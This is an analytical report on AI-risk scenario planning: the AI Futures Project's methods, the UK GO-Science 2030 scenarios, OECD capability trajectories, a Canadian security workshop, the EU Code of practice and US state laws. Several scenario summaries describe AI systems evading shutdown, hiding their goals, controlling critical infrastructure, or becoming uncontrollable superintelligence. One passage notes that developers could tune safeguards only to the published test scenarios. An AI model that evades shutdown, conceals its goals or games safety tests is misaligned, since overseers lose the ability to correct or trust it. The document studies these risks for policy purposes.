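A skilled writer could probably make almost any proposal succeed or fail in a scenario. A supporter of liability could write that OpenBrain's insurers discover the problem with Agent-4 and cancel the company's cover, forcing it to stop, while an opponent could write that the company ignores the insurers.

The AI Futures Project treats a successful story as a minimum requirement rather than proof, like the blueprint a builder submits when bidding for a contract. For small proposals, it suggests starting from the future the author already expects and adding the proposed policy. If the policy changes nothing, the author should look for a scenario in which it matters, then ask how likely that scenario is and how much of the original story they had to change to reach it. This makes it easier to see when a scenario has been rigged to favor the policy, but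 the same author still judges how much change is too much.

The AI Futures Project also checks whether everyone in the story acts in their own interests. A treaty that works only because China never looks for a way to cheat would fail this check. One reader objected that leaders often act on ego or whim. The AI Futures Project replied that a plan may rely on a leader acting against their interests if its author explains why that is likely. Another reader pointed out that scenarios contain unstated assumptions about who has the authority to decide. A story may have "the government" pause AI development when no official has the power to order it.

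The best protection against rigged scenarios is probably to give different people control of different parts of the story. In a tabletop exercise, the person proposing a treaty doesn't decide whether the other side cheats. Planners can also use scenarios that someone else wrote before seeing the proposal. *AI Scenarios 2030*, from the UK Government Office for Science, leaves out any new government action so that officials can add their own policies. Katzke and Futerman's approach is also hard to dismiss as rigged because it starts from assumptions that supporters of the race already accept.

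### Evidence that scenarios changed decisions

The clearest reported change came from the AI Futures Project. While writing a story in which the United States and China agree to pause AI development, the group realised that much of the technology for verifying compliance didn't exist. It went back and added a crash programme to develop it earlier in the story, and says this "changed our current policy priorities". AI 2040, published the following year, relies heavily on verification. The example is believable, but the group was reporting on its own method, and it doesn't say whether anyone funded more verification research as a result.

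Evidence about funders is weaker still. In its 2024 research agenda, *AI Clarity*, Convergence Analysis listed better project funding among the results it hoped for from its scenario programme. Rethink Priorities assumed that scenario analysis already influenced organisations such as the funder Open Philanthropy, but didn't know how much. It estimated that a one-month pilot of its proposed team would cost about $16,000 in salaries. It also gave reasons not to go ahead, including that the best people for the team might do more good elsewhere and that there might be little left to discover.

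*Visions of Victory*, a unit in BlueDot Impact's course on AI governance, lists the theory of victory essay as optional reading. None of these groups identifies a grant that a funder made, cancelled or redirected because of a scenario. Wack, by contrast, could estimate how many of Shell's decision centres had acted on his scenarios.

A funder could cheaply collect better evidence of whether scenarios affect its budget choices. Before and after a scenario exercise, each staff member would write down how they would divide the budget. A second group could do the same, but read ordinary research summaries for the same length of time instead of doing the exercise. If both groups changed their budgets by similar amounts, the scenarios probably added little beyond the extra time spent thinking about the problem.

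## How governments and regulators use scenarios

Some governments have given scenarios a formal role. The UK government wants its departments to plan against one common set. In the European Union, AI companies that sign a code of practice agree to write their own scenarios before they release an advanced model, so the scenarios can differ between companies.

### The UK's common baseline

The UK Government Office for Science (GO-Science) published *AI Scenarios 2030* in June 2026. It worked with the AI Security Institute and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, and officials from most large departments joined its workshops. Outside advisers included Shane Legg of Google DeepMind and the economist Anton Korinek.

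GO-Science based this set on an earlier one, which it built in 2023 and published in April 2025. The team chose five uncertainties and gave each two extreme outcomes, which made 32 combinations. They used morphological analysis to cut these to 13, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. In the update, GO-Science separated job losses from adoption, because wide use of AI doesn't always put people out of work. The update therefore has six uncertainties, each scored from 1 to 5.

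| Scenario | Capability | Distribution | Security | Adoption | Job losses | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

"Distribution" is high when many companies and countries compete at the frontier and the public can easily use the best models. "Security" is high when AI does what its operators intend and criminals can do little harm with it. A score of 1 marks the lowest outcome GO-Science considers plausible for 2030, so even AI with a capability score of 1 is much more capable than the AI of early 2026. The scores are rough, and Slow Burn gets 3 for distribution in the main text but 2 in an annex.

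- **Slow Burn:** Progress slows after 2028 as developers run short of computing power and good data. AI writes nearly all code, but skilled people remain better at strategy and negotiation, and public opposition keeps AI out of many sensitive jobs.
- **Open Frontier:** Progress slows here too, because conflict disrupts the supply of chips. Models that anyone can download nearly catch up with the best private ones. Small firms benefit, but criminals use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and a few rogue systems evade shutdown.
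- **Augmented Growth:** AI can do most of what a remote worker does, but people stay involved in most tasks and many new jobs appear. After some dangerous incidents, allied countries agree on safety standards, though they struggle to check who complies.
- **Transformation Economy:** AI with similar abilities mostly replaces workers. Only half of those who lose their jobs find new ones. Two American companies supply most users, so much of the profit leaves the UK.
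- **Take-Off:** From 2029, AI outperforms experts at almost everything. Its developers are racing China and dismiss the warning signs. The leading system hides its goals and already controls critical systems.

The Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy scenarios are the most useful pair for an economics ministry, because AI is equally capable in both but workers fare very differently.

The set also leaves out some important combinations. Only Take-Off has AI that outperforms experts at almost everything, and its security score is 1, so officials can't use it to study a government or company that keeps firm control of such AI and abuses the power. No scenario has very capable AI that few organisations use, although GO-Science accepts that laws or distrust could lead to this.

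### What changed from the 2023 set

| 2023 scenario | 2026 scenario | Main changes in score |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Adoption from 2 to 1 |
| AI Wild West | Open Frontier | Capability from 3 to 1 |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Adoption from 3 to 5 |
| AI on a Knife Edge, merged with Unpredictable Advanced AI | Take-Off | Safety from 4 to 1, cooperation from 2 to 1 |
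| None | Augmented Growth | New |

GO-Science added the Augmented Growth scenario to balance risks with opportunities. It also changed AI Wild West so that dangerous models spread widely only if progress slows. As a result, the 2026 set omits what may be the worst case for criminal misuse, a future in which AI keeps improving quickly and anyone can download a model close to the best.

The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios Report*, which contains the earlier set of scenarios, includes research into what the public thought of them. The new set lists government departments and outside experts as contributors.

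### How officials are told to use the set

GO-Science recommends three exercises. In *backcasting*, officials describe the future they want in 2030 and work backward to the steps that would lead there. In a *stress test*, they run a policy through all five scenarios and note where it fails. They can also add a *shock*, such as the discovery that agreed safety checks can't cover everything a general-purpose model does.

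Suppose the health ministry plans to buy AI agents from an American company to repair hospital software. The plan works well in Slow Burn, where defenders generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier the attackers are usually ahead, so hospitals still need offline backups. In Transformation Economy the ministry depends on one of two dominant foreign suppliers, which could raise its prices. In Take-Off, the plan gives access to every hospital network in the country to an AI with hidden goals. A ministry that noticed this might still buy the agents, but it would limit their access and practise switching them off.

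The scenarios contain little detail about particular sectors, so GO-Science encourages departments to write their own versions. Its case study is the Department of Health and Social Care, which extended three scenarios further into the future and tested them in interviews with clinicians, regulators, AI companies and others. The department assumed that AI would be highly capable, reasoning that the real uncertainty was how well the health system would use and govern it.

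That choice removed Slow Burn and Open Frontier. It probably made the exercise more realistic about AI, but Open Frontier is the scenario in which criminals most clearly outpace defenders. A department that has to protect hospitals needs a scenario closer to the old AI Wild West, with AI that is both capable and easy to obtain.

Departments can also lose their common baseline if they choose different scenarios from the set. For example, if the health department uses three of the five and the Treasury uses the other two, they can't compare their results. GO-Science reports that departments used the 2023 set widely, but its case study doesn't identify any policy that changed as a result.

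### The OECD's four speeds

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly wealthy countries, built a set of scenarios that vary only in the speed of AI progress. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) describes four speeds and compares each with an older technology. It illustrates the speeds with the length of task that AI can finish at least half the time, measured by how long a human expert would need.

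| Scenario | Assumption about task length | Software tasks, mid-2030 | Web navigation, mid-2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress Stalls | Doubles once, then stops | 4 hours | 4 minutes | Speed of passenger aircraft after 1960 |
| Progress Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days | 1 hour | Antibiotic discovery after the 1960s |
| Progress Continues | Doublings keep their current pace | 24 days | 14 days | Computer chips under Moore's law |
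| Progress Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | Over a month | Over a month | DNA sequencing costs |

The team reviewed research, extrapolated trends and interviewed nine experts, including the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio. An OECD expert group then reviewed the drafts. The team scored nine abilities, from language to robotics, on a scale where 5 is roughly human level. In the "Progress Stalls" scenario, AI stays at 2 or 3 on all nine. In the "Progress Accelerates" scenario, it reaches 5 on seven and 4 on physical manipulation and robotics.

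The four main scenarios assume that these abilities keep improving at about the same rates relative to one another. Eight variants relax this assumption. In "Forgetful AI", for example, AI is creative and monitors its own reasoning well but can't reliably learn anything new on the job. A ministry could use that variant to ask which jobs depend most on experience.

Like GO-Science, the OECD team gives no probabilities for its scenarios. When it asked the experts what they expected by 2030, they thought a wide range of outcomes was plausible, but their expectations matched the Progress Slows and Progress Continues scenarios.

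The OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025* describes the paper as contributing foresight to the safety assessment in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Hobbs and colleagues thank that report's writing team for its input, and Bengio chairs the report, so the paper and the report are not independent.

The UK scenarios are not fully independent of the OECD's either. Hobbs, who drafted the OECD paper, also advised GO-Science, and a sentence about robots appears almost word for word in both documents. The UK's three levels of capability roughly match the OECD's three faster speeds, though the UK set has no counterpart to the slowest, Progress Stalls. The OECD's scenarios are easier to test against events because they include numbers. But the UK's are more useful to a government department, because a hospital manager, for example, needs to know who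 will own the AI and whether patients will trust it, as well as how capable it will be.

### Scenarios that 2026 has overtaken

The OECD's Progress Stalls scenario was out of date for software almost as soon as it was published in February 2026. It allows for only four-hour software tasks in 2030, but GO-Science cites METR's finding that by February 2026 the best models could already complete 12-hour tasks about half the time. Hobbs and colleagues had used information up to October 2025.

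Progress Slows is harder to test. The OECD figures seem to count 24-hour days, so "two days" would mean about 48 hours of work, or six ordinary working days. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR warns that its tasks, as of May 2026, can't reliably measure anything longer than 16 hours. The 24-hour reading comes from METR's estimate of about 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025. Eight doublings of seven months each, starting in October 2025, would bring this to about 584 hours by mid-2030, which matches the OECD's 24 days only if each day has 24 hours.

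The recent pace suggests that AI will pass this mark long before 2030. The figures GO-Science cites rise from 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. This is about 7.5 doublings in 23 months, or one every three months, more than twice as fast as in Progress Continues. However, METR measures well-specified software tasks and has found that AI agents do worse on messier work. The OECD's slower figures for web navigation or robotics could still prove right.

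AI progress could also still stall from its present level. Hobbs and colleagues mention that AI could advance rapidly until 2027 and then plateau. A planner who wants a cautious scenario can use this one, but must start it with the AI of late 2026.

Events haven't contradicted the timing of Slow Burn and Open Frontier, two of the UK scenarios, because progress in both slows only after 2028. Their description of AI in 2030 looks less plausible. It has AI still struggling to produce novel insights, yet AI systems made major discoveries in mathematics during 2026. The description may be more accurate for strategy or negotiation, where nobody can check an answer automatically. In both scenarios, AI also hasn't fully automated AI research by 2030. If Lifland and colleagues are right that AI will probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027, GO-Science may have to rewrite two of its five scenarios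 within about 18 months of publishing them.

### The Canadian security workshop

A Canadian set of scenarios covers the combination missing from Take-Off. The Centre for International Governance Innovation (CIGI), a think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet, held a one-day workshop in Ottawa in March 2025. About 30 people took part, including intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, describes five scenarios that differ in how capable AI becomes, how well people can control it, and how many developers are at the frontier.

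| Scenario | AI by 2030 | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| AI Stall | Today's level, but easier to control | Misuse |
| Precarious Precipice | Advanced, but below human level overall | Gradual disempowerment |
| Hypercompetition | Two or more controllable superintelligences | Extremely fast, AI-driven war |
| Hyperpower | One controllable superintelligence | Global tyranny |
| Rogue ASI | One or more uncontrollable superintelligences | Human extinction |

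The scenarios treat control of AI separately from the number of developers, which shows that reducing one risk can increase another. Better methods of control would make Rogue ASI less likely, but if there were only one leading developer, they could lead to Hyperpower. The workshop's participants therefore also recommended checks to stop a chief executive, political leader or country from using AI to seize power.

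The organisers chose scenarios to reveal neglected dangers, so the prominence of superintelligence is not a forecast. Their main recommendation was that governments start preparing now for AI that could reach or exceed human level within five years. Fifteen months after the workshop, Canada published an AI strategy that did not address security or military considerations, according to the Network for Strategic Analysis (2026), a research network. Other security work may be under way out of public view, but the workshop had no visible effect on the country's main AI policy.

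Canada also has no single baseline. Policy Horizons Canada, the government's foresight body, helped run discussions at the workshop, but its *Foresight on AI* (2026) contains four scenarios.

### What the EU Code asks of companies

European regulators leave the writing of scenarios to companies. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* applies to the most advanced models, and its drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to deal with it. Before releasing such a model, a company that has signed up must carry out these steps:

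1. List the *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, including some that the Code specifies for everyone (Measure 2.1).
2. Develop "appropriate" scenarios for each risk (Measure 2.2).
3. Model each risk, building on those scenarios and using methods that are at least "state of the art" (Measure 3.3).
4. Estimate the probability and severity of the harm (Measure 3.4).
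5. Decide whether the risk is acceptable, with a safety margin for errors in the assessment (Measure 4.1).

This is close to what Touzet and colleagues recommend, which is to build scenarios and estimates together. But Measure 2.2 is a single sentence and leaves the number of scenarios and their level of detail to what is "appropriate". Jackson and colleagues object that the Code doesn't specify which modelling methods are state of the art, and they find no consensus among researchers on which ones are. Some of them developed two of the competing methods, so they have an interest in the answer, but they are right that the Code leaves the question open.

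Two companies could follow these steps and produce results that nobody can compare. Suppose both assess the risk that criminals use their models against hospitals. One writes a single scenario and rates the risk "moderate", while the other models nine attacks and estimates a 2 to 5 percent yearly chance of 100 to 300 million euros in damage. Measure 3.4 gives both kinds of result as examples. A regulator couldn't tell which model was more dangerous, or whether the first company had considered failed backups.

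This flexibility has some advantages. If the Code required ten scenarios for each risk, companies could pad their reports with near-duplicates. If it prescribed a method, companies might have to keep using it after researchers found it to be badly wrong. The drafters wanted effort to be proportionate to the risk, and a company with an unusual model may need unusual scenarios.

Scenarios are also only loosely linked to decisions. Under Measure 4.1, companies define levels of risk by what a model can do, and may also include estimates of harm. A company must consider its scenario work when deciding whether a risk is acceptable, but it can use a score on a capability test as the limit.

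OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, for example, covers the same four risks that the Code specifies for every company, and its published risk levels describe only capabilities. Those levels are consistent with Measure 4.1, but they don't let outsiders compare OpenAI's estimates of harm with another developer's.

### Two American state laws

State laws in the United States require less. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires published frameworks but shortens the deadline for incident reports to 72 hours. Neither law requires companies to write scenarios, and Jackson and colleagues note that SB 53, like the EU's rules, largely leaves the method of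 assessment open.

SB 53 still influences which scenarios a company will consider, because it defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident has to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than a billion dollars of damage. The AI model must also have helped someone make a weapon of mass destruction, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control. If a gang used a model to shut one hospital for a week, the harm would probably fall below the threshold. Gradual disempowerment falls outside the definition however bad it gets, because it isn't a single incident.

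### Should regulators and companies use the same set?

A regulator could make assessments comparable by giving every company the same scenarios. Bank regulators already do this when they describe a hypothetical recession and ask each large bank how much it would lose. If five AI companies analysed the same hospital attack, the regulator could see if one estimated a tenth of the damage that the others did, and ask why. Small developers would also save the cost of writing their own scenarios, and companies would find it harder to choose only threats that their safeguards already handle.

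One danger of shared scenarios is that everyone would prepare for the same few threats. Suppose there are 100 serious threats and each of five companies has time to study ten. If all five must study the same ten, no one studies the other 90. If each company instead picks ten at random, at least one company studies about 41 of the threats, because the chance that all five miss a given threat is 0.9^5, or 59 percent.

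Real companies don't choose at random. They read the same papers and consult the same experts, so even without an official set they might study only 15 or 20 threats between them. The UK, OECD and Canadian sets were produced by overlapping groups of people, which suggests this worry is realistic. An official set would then reduce variety less than the calculation implies, but it would also make the remaining variety harder to recover.

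A compromise would be to require a small core of scenarios and have each company add its own. In the example, six common scenarios and four random choices per company would cover about 24 threats, and the regulator could compare companies' results on the six common ones. This seems better than either extreme, as long as the regulator reads the additional scenarios as carefully as the core ones. Otherwise, companies will soon treat them as a formality.

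Companies might also build safeguards that work only for the published scenarios. A developer that knew the core included an attack through a hospital's appointment system could train its model to refuse that specific request. The regulator could reduce this problem by withholding some details, such as which system the gang attacks first, until the company had finished its safeguards.

Governments are also poorly placed to write scenarios about their own misuse of AI. The UK set leaves out new government action, so none of its five scenarios can show a British minister using AI to escape Parliament's control. If a core set is meant to cover coups, people outside government should write at least part of it.

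The EU could introduce a core set of scenarios without rewriting its Code. Measure 2.1 already requires companies to take account of relevant information from the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees these models, when they list possible risks, and then to use what they gather in their risk modelling. The AI Office could publish a few scenarios and ask companies to model them alongside their own. The Office couldn't rely on Measure 2.1 to make every company calculate results the same way, so it would also need to agree on a common format.

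Someone would have to keep the core up to date. The Code's drafters warned in 2025 that nobody at the AI Office was responsible for monitoring the frontier of AI development, and asked for a foresight unit to do it. They also suggested reviewing the Code about every two years. If the length of software tasks that AI can complete kept doubling every three months, it would grow 256-fold between reviews. The drafters wanted the AI Office to issue guidance in the meantime. That guidance could include updated scenarios.
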